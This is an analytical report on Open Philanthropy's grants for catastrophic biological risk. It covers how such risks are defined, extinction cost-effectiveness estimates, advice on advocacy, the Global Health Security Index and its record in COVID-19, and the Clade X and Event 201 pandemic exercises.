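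Ebola in 2014 overwhelmed the governments of the countries where it spread, but it stayed largely in one region and an international response ended it. In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, the speaker excluded SARS and MERS from the category of catastrophic biological risks for a similar reason. He called them "pathogens of critical regional importance", a phrase he borrowed from the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, and added that outbreaks outside the category can still be very disruptive.

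HIV/AIDS meets every condition except suddenness. Palmer and colleagues questioned that condition, arguing that several modest events could add up to a catastrophe, for example if an attacker released different agents in different places or combined an outbreak with a cyber attack. They also argued that slow damage to a population's health or genes should count. The center applied its own wording loosely. When its 2019 team listed scenarios that could illustrate GCBRs, they included a slow pandemic like HIV/AIDS and a crop disease that leads to famine. The strict reading of "sudden" matters because it excludes the endemic diseases that kill most people in poor countries, such as malaria and tuberculosis, which could otherwise qualify.

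Classifying engineered pathogens as catastrophic biological risks, or ranking them highest, requires predicting what people will be able to make and willing to release. A laboratory has reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch, and other researchers altered mousepox so that it killed every infected animal and overcame a vaccine. Neither result shows that a version that infects humans would spread worldwide, outpace drugs and vaccines, and do lasting damage.

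### Whether to single out engineered agents

In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2017), Jaime Yassif, the Open Philanthropy officer behind the center's first grants, set the scale of such risks at more than a hundred million deaths or an equivalent harm, such as an organism that damaged fertility across the world. She expected failures at that scale to cascade through other systems, and thought engineered pathogens might be more likely than natural outbreaks to reach it. She recommended practical steps, particularly better diagnostic tools and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. She wrote that Open Philanthropy was very interested in the tools most useful against novel and engineered pathogens because it regarded them as a "particularly acute" risk.

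Palmer and colleagues favoured a broad focus because nobody knows which biological risks, or which combinations of them, could lead to long-term disaster. They also objected to counting only deaths, since an agent that left people disabled for years and in need of expensive care might do more harm than one that killed quickly. They added that fear of a catastrophe could do damage if it led a government to reorganize around less important risks and left it vulnerable for generations.

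Other commentators broadened the subject further. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, warned about fungi. Maurizio Barbeschi of the World Health Organization wanted more attention to how biological and social systems interact. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, wrote that if a single biological event kills 100 million people in the next 50 years, there is a good chance that nobody will recognize its magnitude from the start. Officials therefore can't wait for an outbreak to meet a definition of catastrophic risk before they act, and can use the definition only to decide in advance what to prepare for.

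On the broad view, most of the center's ordinary work on outbreaks is relevant to catastrophic risk, while on Yassif's narrower view, much of it misses the main threat and the money should go to tools against pathogens nobody has seen. Manheim later criticized the presumption behind the narrower view, arguing that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than earlier analyses and the historical record suggest, which makes it harder to rank them below engineered ones with confidence.

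### Putting a price on extinction

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) tries to calculate whether society should spend money to prevent a biological attack that kills everyone, given that such an attack is very unlikely. It appeared in the same issue of *Health Security* as the center's definition of catastrophic biological risk, separately from a short commentary the two men also contributed. Both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie later handled the center's 2019 grant for Open Philanthropy.

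They argued that a disease could cause human extinction, though it would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every countermeasure, and deadlier pathogens often spread less. Disease has driven some amphibians and one species of rat extinct, and epidemics after European contact killed between 86 and 98 per cent of some Native American peoples. No known pathogen combines the worst traits, but each trait exists in some pathogen. Rabies is almost always fatal without treatment, and chickenpox reaches more than 95 per cent of some populations.

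To estimate the risk of extinction, they used three methods:

- A survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05 per cent for a natural one.
- A risk assessment of American research on dangerous flu strains put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover research in other countries, which gave 0.016 to 0.8 per cent. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction.
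- Deaths from terrorism and war follow a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor. For chemical and biological terrorism that factor is about three. Extended to attacks that kill more than five billion people, and with the assumption that a tenth of those end in extinction, the pattern gives a yearly risk of about 1.4 in a million. The same exercise for biological warfare gives about 0.5 in a million.

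They then priced a programme to reduce these risks. Drawing on World Bank estimates, they put the cost of bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards, and keeping them there for a century, at about $250 billion. They assumed that this would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 per cent and the risk of extinction by only 1 per cent, since someone trying to kill everyone would design around medical defences. The cost of saving a year of life is

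C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost, N the number of events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the spending removes. For extinction they set L at about 10¹⁶ life-years, roughly ten billion people alive at any time for another 1.6 million years, which is how long *Homo erectus* lasted. For everything else they counted 50 years for each death.

| Threat | Expected number in a century | Loss per event | Risk removed | Cost per life-year |
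|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small incident | 100 | 1–10 deaths | 20% | $25 million–$250 million |
| Larger attack | 10 | 100–1,000 deaths | 20% | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 deaths | 20% | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction (survey) | 0.0005–0.02 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction (flu research) | 0.0000016–0.00008 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $31–$1,600 |
| Extinction (power law) | 0.00005–0.00014 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $18–$50 |

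Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity. They called the estimates rough guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude and recommended more research before anyone committed large sums.

The result depends mostly on the size of L. When they discounted future benefits by 5 per cent a year, as a policymaker concerned with people alive now might, the survey estimate rose to between $1,300 and $52,000 per life-year. That still looks like good value, since health systems in rich countries usually accept anything below $100,000. The flu-research estimate rose to between $330,000 and $16 million, and the power-law estimate to between $190,000 and $500,000. They conceded that basic healthcare is better value on those figures, but maintained that within biosecurity the worst case deserves priority over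 small attacks. The top of the flu-research range is well above their undiscounted figure for disasters, however, so that claim holds for only part of the range.

The calculation bears on whether Open Philanthropy needed the risk of extinction to justify its grants. Every row of the table evaluates the same programme, stronger health systems everywhere, so the table cannot show that a programme aimed specifically at extinction would do better than a general one. If anything, it supports the shared-systems argument for spending on ordinary preparedness. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did recommend measures particular to the worst case, but they did not calculate the value of those measures. They wanted diagnostics that can identify an unknown pathogen, vaccine templates that manufacturers can adapt quickly, and more staff for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.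 The convention's support unit had three people and cost less than $1 million a year, against about $77 million for the equivalent body on chemical weapons.

The table also counts natural pandemics only if they end in extinction, as part of the survey estimate, so it leaves out the kind of event that best fits the center's definition. If a pandemic on the scale of 1918 killed 50 million people once a century, and the $250 billion programme prevented one in five such pandemics, the same formula would give a cost of $500 per life-year. That is within the flu-research estimate's range for extinction, and it counts only people alive at the time of the pandemic. Someone who rejects longtermism or distrusts the extinction figures could reach much the same view of global health systems from this simpler calculation.

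### Advice for advocates

The center next studied how to make such an argument to people who don't think in expected values. For *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (2019), Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues interviewed 44 experts by telephone over six months in 2017. They came from 19 disciplines and 11 countries, and included life scientists, historians of plague, public health officials and specialists in existential risk. In spring 2018 the team interviewed 20 more people, who had helped bring nuclear winter, bioterrorism or climate change to public attention. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its intended users included philanthropists, according to the center's *Center for Health Security makes recommendations for heightening awareness and motivating action* (2019).

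The interviewees did not share the center's definition. Asked for examples, most named natural pandemics such as the 1918 influenza and the Black Death. Some named malaria or HIV/AIDS, and several thought the 2014 Ebola epidemic might qualify. One historian cited syphilis in Hawaii, which lowered fertility for generations. Those who thought first of engineered agents argued that no natural pandemic had ever stopped humanity from adapting and moving on. Even people who knew the subject well disagreed, so the study's advice is mostly about how to win support without agreement on what counts as a catastrophic biological risk.

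The first piece of advice was to say "pandemic" instead of "GCBR". Interviewees criticized the term GCBR more often than they praised it. They found it clumsy and hard to translate, and one feared that talk of global catastrophe would make listeners "roll their eyes". "Pandemic" was already familiar in many countries and could cover both the near-certain return of severe influenza and the release of an engineered virus. Schoch-Spana and colleagues partly recognized the drawback of this change. They warned that thinking only of natural threats could leave society unprepared for designed ones, yet "pandemic" is likely to bring to mind the natural examples that most of their interviewees had already named. The word has also become less useful since then. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation and a former White House official, said in an interview for Founders Pledge's later donor guide,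 *Global catastrophic biological risks*, that policymakers were suffering from "pandemic fatigue".

The interviewees most often recommended justifying spending on preparation for an unlikely event by stressing its co-benefits, as Henderson and Open Philanthropy had already done. One interviewee called the infrastructure that people need every day "an easier sell for donors, for governments". The team thought this argument mattered most in countries where disease already cuts many lives short. The study added evidence that specialists in several countries considered it the most persuasive argument.

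Schoch-Spana and colleagues also advised against extreme scenarios, mainly because trying to shock people can leave them feeling helpless, as climate advocates had found. The history of nuclear winter suggested that such scenarios could also damage scientific credibility. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues predicted that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would cool the earth by 15 degrees Celsius or more. Their main scenario assumed 5,000 megatons. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and his co-authors assumed 10,000, because they "wished to impress decision-makers" with the long-term effects. Sagan announced the theory in *Parade*, a popular magazine, before *Science* published the paper. Critics replied that the effects would amount to a "nuclear autumn", and some scientists thought that the worst-case assumptions and Sagan's politics had damaged the theory's credibility. Schoch-Spana's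 team concluded that advocates should include middling scenarios, which look both grave and manageable.

Their bioterrorism interviews suggest the opposite. People who had warned about biological weapons in the 1990s recalled that frightening demonstrations worked, and they singled out Dark Winter, the center's 2001 smallpox exercise. One called it "transformative" when Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could threaten a city. Warnings about nuclear winter did not fail entirely either, since the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later told President Reagan that they had influenced his thinking on nuclear arms. Extreme scenarios may both attract attention and lose credibility, which would explain both sets of memories. GCBRs present a further difficulty, because a more moderate scenario may no longer describe a global catastrophe.

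The next recommendation, to offer solutions, reconciles some of this. A bioterrorism expert summarized it as "hurt 'em and heal 'em", which meant showing the audience what could happen and then giving them a short list of things to do. Climate advocates said that practical steps, such as recycling, made climate change easier for people to handle. Interviewees thought that policymakers would set aside an insoluble problem and work on something else, and one argued that even bad solutions were useful for starting a discussion. The team considered disease well suited to this approach because people can interrupt an epidemic at many points, whereas they can't do much about a supervolcano.

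Schoch-Spana and colleagues told advocates to tie catastrophic biological risk to current events and to have proposals ready when a crisis comes. One interviewee had struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but members of Congress began contacting him the next day. Another thought the anthrax letters had done more to raise awareness of bioterrorism than anything he had said. Such attention fades, however. Press coverage of global warming, for example, rose sharply after the climate scientist James Hansen testified to Congress during the hot summer of 1988, then fell as people forgot the heat. The team therefore recommended alliances with groups that had related interests, to sustain support between crises.

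The final recommendation was that advocates describe a catastrophe as more than a health problem. One interviewee said that a treasury minister looks for threats to jobs and wealth, not to health. Others suggested telling security officials that a pandemic could destabilize borders or even set off a war between India and Pakistan. Several saw the national security community as a natural ally because of its "tolerance for thinking about worst-case catastrophes". This advice invites the problem that critics of securitized health describe, in which security officials join the cause and then direct it. The team reported those criticisms in its history of bioterrorism but did not explain how advocates could recruit the security community and avoid this problem.

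The advice rests entirely on expert testimony about what persuades people, and the team did not test the messages on legislators or the public. Its three historical cases were all threats that had reached the public agenda, so the team could not compare them with warnings that nobody noticed. One of the three was the campaign of the center's own founder. The advice is a careful record of what experienced advocates believe rather than a tested method, though several parts of it agree with other research on how people prepare for disasters.

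### Two objections from the interviews

A minority of interviewees opposed emphasizing co-benefits. One compared preparing for a "rainy day in Florida" with preparing for a major hurricane, and thought that treating catastrophes as routine was politically dangerous because they would not get the planning and money they deserved. One interviewee said of such risks that "they won't get funded, and people won't take them seriously". Most interviewees relied on the shared-systems argument instead.

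That argument doesn't quite answer the objection, which is about what gets funded, though it may be right about the systems. A minister who accepts the co-benefits argument will fund measures that help in both ordinary and extreme outbreaks, but the argument gives no reason to fund those useful only in extreme ones, such as plans for replacing essential workers who have died. There is some historical support for the dissenters too. American biodefense budgets grew fastest after the anthrax letters, when officials regarded the threat as exceptional, while the slow work of raising national health systems to international standards was incomplete in two-thirds of countries in 2014. The two histories differ in many other ways, including the wealth of the governments, so they don't prove the point. The center's division of effort was a reasonable compromise, since a separate programme for catastrophic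 risk provided a budget for work that co-benefits could not justify.

The other objection was that much of the world would see GCBR as a concern of rich countries. Most interviewees who discussed the question said that the term did not resonate widely and described it as "very westernized". Others feared that it would look like a "boutique interest of the developed world" that set aside the infections already killing people elsewhere. One summarized the attitude in developing countries roughly as follows: your organization cares about pandemics, but our children are dying of malaria and tuberculosis.

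Schoch-Spana and colleagues suggested two replies, using the word "pandemic" and pointing to co-benefits. Changing the word does little, because the imagined critic in that summary was complaining about pandemics. The dispute is over which deaths to put first, and the definition already settles that by requiring suddenness. The co-benefits argument is the better reply. An interviewee argued that a health system that can handle cholera or malaria will cope better with a new disease, and poor countries have strong reasons to want that, since epidemics usually hit them hardest. Rich countries also held most of the vaccine during the 2009 flu pandemic, so a warning about the next one needs to come with a promise to share vaccine.

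Whether this answer is honest depends on what donors pay for. Clinics and laboratories that treat malaria would benefit the critic even if the catastrophe never comes, but if the money goes to narrow surveillance for new viruses, the critic was right. The research on securitized health that Akhavein and colleagues reviewed suggests that such narrow spending is common. At the time, the few organizations working on the subject were mostly in Europe and the United States. The center's team recommended a more international network of GCBR scholars, which might help by giving people from the affected countries some say in the priorities.

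### Why climate change was harder

The three historical cases shared many communication problems. Scientists disagreed in public, audiences thought the danger remote, and advocates struggled to explain technical work. Schoch-Spana and colleagues thought climate change faced one obstacle that disease did not. Modern economies run on fossil fuels, so anyone who accepted the risk had to consider measures that would reduce an industry's income. They wrote that accepting the danger of asteroids, or even of infectious disease, "does not innately lead to economic disadvantages".

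Fossil-fuel companies responded by creating think tanks and lobbying politicians. The Cato Institute, a think tank that had received more than $100,000 from oil companies, published articles stressing uncertainty about warming. The team cited a study of 224 publications on climate change from conservative think tanks between 1990 and 1997, of which 159 tried to discredit the case for concern. Scientific disagreement that might have faded in another field continued because the industry was paying to prolong it.

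The contrast holds well for the programme the center was promoting. Stockpiles, vaccines and surveillance create customers for drug companies and budgets for agencies, and hardly anybody loses money when a government decides that pandemics are dangerous. The contrast holds less well for prevention, because resistance is most likely where the danger comes from the way people earn a living. The team noted that modern livestock farming could make a devastating flu strain more likely, and stricter hygiene on pig and poultry farms would cost farmers money. The United States also stopped funding some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses for three years, at the expense of the researchers who did them.

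Most of the center's advice assumes an audience that is distracted or sceptical but has nothing to lose by agreeing. Co-benefits, familiar words and modest scenarios can persuade such people, but they are much less effective against opponents whose income depends on the risky activity. Advanced AI is more like fossil fuels than influenza in this respect, because the companies that build the most capable systems also sell them.

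## The Global Health Security Index, the pandemic exercises and COVID-19

While the Johns Hopkins center was asking experts how to win attention for catastrophic risks, it was also developing a ranking of countries by their readiness for epidemics, intended to attract that attention. It published the ranking, the Global Health Security Index, in October 2019 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organization that works to prevent disasters involving nuclear and biological weapons. The center also ran pandemic exercises in 2018 and 2019. COVID-19 appeared within weeks of the ranking and the second exercise, and it tested the claim that ordinary preparedness protects against extreme events.

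NTI had taken up global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) early. Beth Cameron, who ran its biological programme, responded to the center's 2017 definition with an article. According to NTI's *New Analysis*, she argued that the world was largely unprepared for a fast-spreading, highly lethal and politically destabilizing event. NTI describes three lines of work on such risks. It tries to persuade decision-makers to act, and the ranking is part of that effort. It works to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention and discourage states from developing weapons. It also develops methods for detecting unknown pathogens and containing large outbreaks.

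### How the Index scores a country

Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues (2019), in *Building Collective Action and Accountability*, presented the first Global Health Security Index, which covers 195 countries. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security designed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that collected the data. Open Philanthropy, the Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation paid for it. Development took two and a half years, including a year in which 110 researchers gathered and checked data, according to the center's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index finds no country is prepared for epidemics*.

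The acknowledgements credit Jaime Yassif with contributing from the project's conception to its completion. She was working at NTI when the Index came out, but she was still responsible for Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants when the project's expert panel first met in April 2017, so she probably began contributing while working for the funder.

The World Health Organization had already introduced Joint External Evaluations, voluntary reviews of a country's public health capacities, after the west African Ebola epidemic, but only about half of eligible states had gone through one. The Index team used only public sources, so no government could opt out, but countries lost points if they kept their biosecurity plans secret. The team invited all 195 governments to correct their data, and 16 replied.

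The researchers produced a score in four steps:

1. They answered 140 questions about each country, most of them yes or no. A few have more levels. A country gets three points if it requires drug tests, background checks and psychological tests for people who handle dangerous pathogens, and one point if it requires only one of these.
2. They grouped the answers into 85 subindicators, and those into 34 indicators.
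3. They combined the indicators into six category scores from 0 to 100.
4. They multiplied each category score by a weight and added the results. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries had chosen the weights.

The methodology includes a worked example for an unnamed country. The country is almost certainly Australia, because its published scores for detection, response, health system and international norms match the example exactly.

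| Category | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the emergence or release of pathogens | 68.9 | 16.3% | 11.2 |
| Detection and reporting | 97.3 | 19.2% | 18.7 |
| Rapid response | 65.9 | 19.2% | 12.7 |
| Health system | 63.5 | 16.7% | 10.6 |
| Compliance with international norms | 77.0 | 15.8% | 12.2 |
| Risk environment | 79.8 | 12.8% | 10.2 |
| **Overall** | | | **75.6** |

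The average score was 40.2 for all countries and 51.9 for high-income countries. Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country was fully prepared. Countries scored lowest on health systems, averaging 26.4. Thailand, which had stopped its first imported case of MERS from spreading, ranked sixth despite being a middle-income country.

The United States came first with 83.5. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported that the country ranked highest in four of the six categories.

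### Where catastrophic risk appears in the Index

The Index's report quotes the center's definition of GCBRs but also describes them as events that could undermine civilization's long-term potential. The center's definition does not include that phrase, and adding it brings the Index closer to Open Philanthropy's understanding of the term.

Cameron and colleagues marked 21 of the 85 subindicators as particularly relevant to catastrophic risk. Nine concern laboratories and research, covering biosecurity in the narrow sense (guarding dangerous materials against theft and misuse), biosafety (preventing accidents) and oversight of dual-use research (work that others could turn to harmful ends). The other 12 are ordinary preparedness measures, such as electronic disease reporting, a national emergency plan, emergency funding and a system for dispensing medicines.

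Countries scored worst on the laboratory measures, with 99 per cent scoring low on dual-use research and 81 per cent on biosecurity. No country required DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. These findings gave the center and NTI a list of specific laws that almost every government had failed to pass, which earlier writing on catastrophic risk had lacked.

However, they had little effect on the ranking. Biosecurity, biosafety and dual-use research together make up 46.6 per cent of the prevention category, which is 16.3 per cent of the total, so they account for 7.6 per cent of a country's overall score. In the worked example, the country scored 62.7, 50.0 and 33.3 on the three, which contributed about 3.7 of its 75.6 points. With zero on all three, it would still have scored about 72 and stayed in the top tier, which starts at 66.7. Vaccination rates alone have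 more weight than biosecurity.

So a government that wanted to raise its rank would do better to improve disease reporting than to regulate laboratories, and the index gives it little reason to do work that matters only in a catastrophe. Cameron and colleagues acknowledged that their 21 subindicators were "not sufficient" for catastrophic events, partly because the field was still working out which capabilities would be needed and how to measure them.

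### Clade X and Event 201

The center also addressed this problem through tabletop exercises, in which senior people gather in a room and decide how to respond to an unfolding crisis. It had run Dark Winter and, later, Atlantic Storm.

The exercise that Representative Walden described to Congress in 2018 was Clade X, which the center held in Washington that May with money from Open Philanthropy. Ten players, mostly former senior officials and politicians, acted as the president's advisers for a day. In the scenario, a fringe group that wanted to reduce the world's population had engineered a virus from parainfluenza, a common respiratory virus, and Nipah, a rare and very deadly one. The simulated death toll was 150 million when play ended, and the designers projected that it could reach 900 million without a vaccine.

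After the exercise, the center made six recommendations. It called for the ability to make vaccines and drugs against a new pathogen within months, a stronger global health security system, a better national public health system, a plan to mobilize American hospitals, an international strategy for research that raises pandemic risks, and better preparation in the national security community. Although the scenario involved an engineered weapon, only the recommendation on research addressed where such a weapon might come from. The other five would apply equally to a natural pandemic.

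Event 201 followed on 18 October 2019 at a New York hotel. Its name came from an estimate that the world has about 200 epidemic events a year, to which the next severe pandemic would add one. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* lists the center, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation as hosts, and Open Philanthropy as the funder. The exercise lasted three and a half hours and used pre-recorded news broadcasts, live briefings and moderated discussion. Nearly 130 invited guests watched in person, and anyone could watch online.

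The 15 players came mostly from business and international bodies. They included executives from Marriott, Lufthansa, UPS and the public relations firm Edelman, as well as George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA. They formed a "Pandemic Emergency Board" facing a fictional coronavirus named CAPS, which passed from bats to pigs to people and killed 65 million in 18 months. Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* lists their four subjects as drugs and vaccines, trade and travel, the economic damage, and communication.

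The hosts published seven recommendations on 17 January 2020, when a real coronavirus was already spreading in Wuhan. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) presented them as a call for cooperation between governments and companies. The recommendations included larger international stockpiles, continued trade and travel during a pandemic, more vaccine manufacturing capacity, and more effort against misinformation.

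Within days, people on social media were falsely claiming that Event 201 proved its organizers had planned the outbreak, or at least known of it. On 24 January the center replied that the exercise had not been a prediction and that its simulated death toll did not apply to the new virus. The claims persisted, and a widely shared sequel to the film *Plandemic*, released in August 2020, gave the exercise a central place. The guest list helped the claims spread, since the exercise had brought together the Gates Foundation, the head of China's disease control agency and a former CIA official seven or eight weeks before the first known cases.

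The center's 2018 report on pandemic pathogens had already listed coronaviruses among the viruses to watch, so the coincidence needs no such explanation. Realistic exercises, run for long enough, will sometimes closely match real events. When monkeypox spread in several countries in 2022, social media users found a 2021 NTI exercise in which a fictional monkeypox outbreak began at about the same date, and NTI had to publish a statement explaining itself. These episodes showed that people can treat a vivid scenario as evidence against those who wrote it, and that this danger grows as the scenario becomes more plausible.

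### The ranking meets a pandemic

The United States came first in the Index, but by May 2022 it had recorded more than a million deaths from COVID-19, more than any other country. Critics had noticed the contradiction within months of the outbreak.

Researchers then tested the whole ranking. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both measures with the time countries took to detect their first case and with deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The two measures agreed closely with each other (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), but neither correlated strongly with deaths. The Index's correlation with deaths was 0.31, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to report slightly more deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (2020) based the conclusion in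 its title on members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By 2022, *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* cited more than a dozen attempts to relate the Index to the course of the epidemic, most of which found that the Index had failed.

Nuzzo, Cameron and their co-leader Jessica Bell replied in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2020 that the Index measured what a country was able to do and could not predict whether its leaders would do it. The Index's detailed ratings had also shown American weaknesses. They put the United States in the bottom tier for access to healthcare, because the government does not guarantee it and patients pay a great deal out of pocket.

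The reply is reasonable about the American case, but if the quality of leadership matters more than almost anything the Index measures, a high score is less informative to a government than the ranking suggests. Cameron and colleagues had written that they gave priority to "functional, tested, proven capabilities" and not merely to capacities on paper. They had also included a category for political and social risks, in which the United States scored 78.2 and tied for 19th place. The United States kept its first place overall in the 2021 edition, NTI's *Advancing Collective Action and Accountability Amid Global Crisis* (2021), which Open Philanthropy also helped to fund.

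The early tests relied on reported deaths, which understate the toll in countries with few laboratories and poor death registration. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 killed the old far more often than the young. Both problems make well-prepared countries look worse than they were. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between score and death rate also changed over time in the main countries of the European Union plus the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic it was 0.52, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have higher death rates. It had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, with higher-scoring countries tending to have lower death rates. Vaccination may account for part of the reversal. The group is small, though, and leaves out the poorer countries where the Index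 found the worst gaps.

The most careful analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), corrects for the flaws one at a time. It compared death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case, holding national income constant. The table gives the ratio of death rates associated with a score ten points higher, so a ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

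| Measure of deaths, 300 days after the first case | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for missing data | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Corrected for missing data and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

With both corrections, a score ten points higher went with about 10 per cent fewer deaths, a result only just distinguishable from no effect. The association was stronger at 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84 and an interval of 0.75 to 0.95. The countries differ in many other ways, so the study cannot prove that preparedness saved lives. It does remove the paradox, since better-prepared countries looked worse in 2020 partly because they were better at counting deaths.

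### What COVID-19 says about the worst case

The corrected figures give some support to Open Philanthropy's shared-systems argument for funding general preparedness. Ordinary capacities seem to have helped, and most in the first hundred days, when early intervention is supposed to matter.

A benefit of 10 or 15 per cent is valuable in a pandemic like COVID-19, but it would not prevent a civilization-threatening one. COVID-19 was also a fairly mild test. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) calls it a warning shot that fell short of the catastrophic scale. It is hard to say how the result would carry over to a deadlier disease. People might obey health officials more readily if a disease killed a third of those it infected, and governments might not hesitate as they did in early 2020. But there would be less time to respond, and fewer nurses and drivers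 would be willing to go to work.

The objection that ordinary preparedness misses the main danger came from within effective altruism. Gregory Lewis, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in a 2020 profile for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact. He argued that existing biosecurity work often overlooks risks of this size and mostly does not address the ways they are likely to arise.

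Lewis's argument depends on his threshold for a threat to civilization. He sets it roughly at the death of a tenth of humanity, or nearly 800 million people, which is at the upper limit of anything in recorded history. Neither COVID-19 nor the 65 million simulated deaths of Event 201 comes close, and Clade X reaches the threshold only in its projection without a vaccine. Antibiotic resistance also falls short, with a worst-case estimate of 100 million deaths over 35 years, and Lewis notes that humanity survived most of its history without antibiotics.

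He thinks people are more likely than nature to cause an event that crosses the line. Humans have survived natural disease for some 200,000 years, which suggests that the natural risk in any one century is low. No such record exists for engineered pathogens. He puts the chance of a man-made catastrophe this century at around 1 per cent or more, and calls his figures guesses.

Lewis accepts much of the shared-systems argument, and adds that conventional planners also want to avoid mass death, even if they give less thought to the distant future. He compares the existing spending to a collection of arrows that point roughly, but not exactly, towards reducing catastrophic risk. A donor can respond in three ways:

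- Give to conventional biosecurity as it stands and accept whatever benefit spills over. Lewis calls this "buying the index", in the stock-market sense.
- Add to the existing work where it matters most for catastrophes, or persuade people in the field to give them more weight.
- Pay for separate work that has little to do with the existing field.

Lewis prefers adding to the existing work, because the field is large and many of its people would cooperate. The American government alone planned to spend about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Lewis estimated that current spending was worth roughly $1 billion a year after adjusting for how poorly it fits the problem. Shifting a small share of this spending could achieve more than a private donor's own programme. He adds that untargeted giving could still compete if it were much cheaper to arrange.

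By this standard the Johns Hopkins grants were mixed. Two-thirds of the center's effort went to general health security, which was close to funding the field across the board, and the remaining third was the targeted work that Lewis recommends. The Global Health Security Index also included catastrophic-risk measures in a conventional framework, but gave them so little weight that most of the score reflects ordinary preparedness.

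The center's division of effort is much easier to defend if the threshold is 50 million deaths instead of 800 million. Lewis himself says that a lower threshold would shift priorities back towards conventional ones. The two sides disagree about where to set the threshold, and the argument cannot settle this because nobody knows how large a disaster civilization could withstand.

### Preventing weapons and blocking transmission

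NTI and Open Philanthropy both put more emphasis on extreme cases after COVID-19, in different ways. Yassif and her co-authors at NTI concentrated on preventing biological weapons from being made. They proposed denying materials and expertise to terrorist groups, which have limited money and skill. For states, which are too capable for that approach, they proposed making biological weapons less attractive through more openness about research, a reliable way to trace the source of an outbreak, and penalties for violations. NTI had proposed a team under the UN secretary-general to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin, because no existing body clearly has that job. These proposals would not improve hospitals, though more openness about outbreaks would also help with natural ones.

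Open Philanthropy's staff turned towards technology. In January 2022 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had handled the center's 2019 renewal, and Ethan Alley published *Concrete Biosecurity Projects* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. They listed projects that they thought could each cut catastrophic biological risk by something like 1 per cent or more:

- a center for the early detection of new pathogens;
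- protective equipment far better and easier to wear than existing masks and suits;
- faster development of drugs and vaccines;
- a stronger Biological Weapons Convention;
- ways of sterilizing air and surfaces;
- refuges in which some people could survive the worst outcome.

Several of these, such as good respirators and systems that disinfect indoor air, work against a virus nobody has identified, even one that an attacker designed to defeat vaccines. Most of the Index's indicators lack this property. These measures also depend less on the quality of a country's leadership, to which the Index attributed the American result. Snyder-Beattie made a similar case in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, describing a plan built on protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, detection, and medical countermeasures.

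The change was in emphasis, since the center's 2018 report had also included detection and vaccines among its technologies, and the funder continued to support the center.

The newer projects vary in how well they fit the co-benefits argument. Cleaner indoor air would prevent colds and influenza every winter, so a school or an employer might pay for it without considering catastrophes. A stockpile of respirators is useful mainly in an emergency, and a refuge has no everyday use. Both need funders who believe the worst case could happen, as the minority of the center's interviewees who distrusted co-benefits had warned. The technologies are also less proven than the list might suggest. Respirators protect people who wear them properly, but during COVID-19 many people would not wear even a simple mask.

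## The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019, eight months before it renewed the Johns Hopkins center's funding, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET would advise officials on technologies that affect national and international security, starting with AI. This was Open Philanthropy's first large grant for AI policy. As at Johns Hopkins, it was funding a university research center with an audience in government, but it was much less sure what that audience wanted.

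### The case for a new center

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected people to demand government action on AI more often if research kept advancing quickly. Decisions about funding or regulation could greatly affect the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy wanted officials to have well-informed advisers when those decisions came, and it named no policies that it wanted the center to promote.

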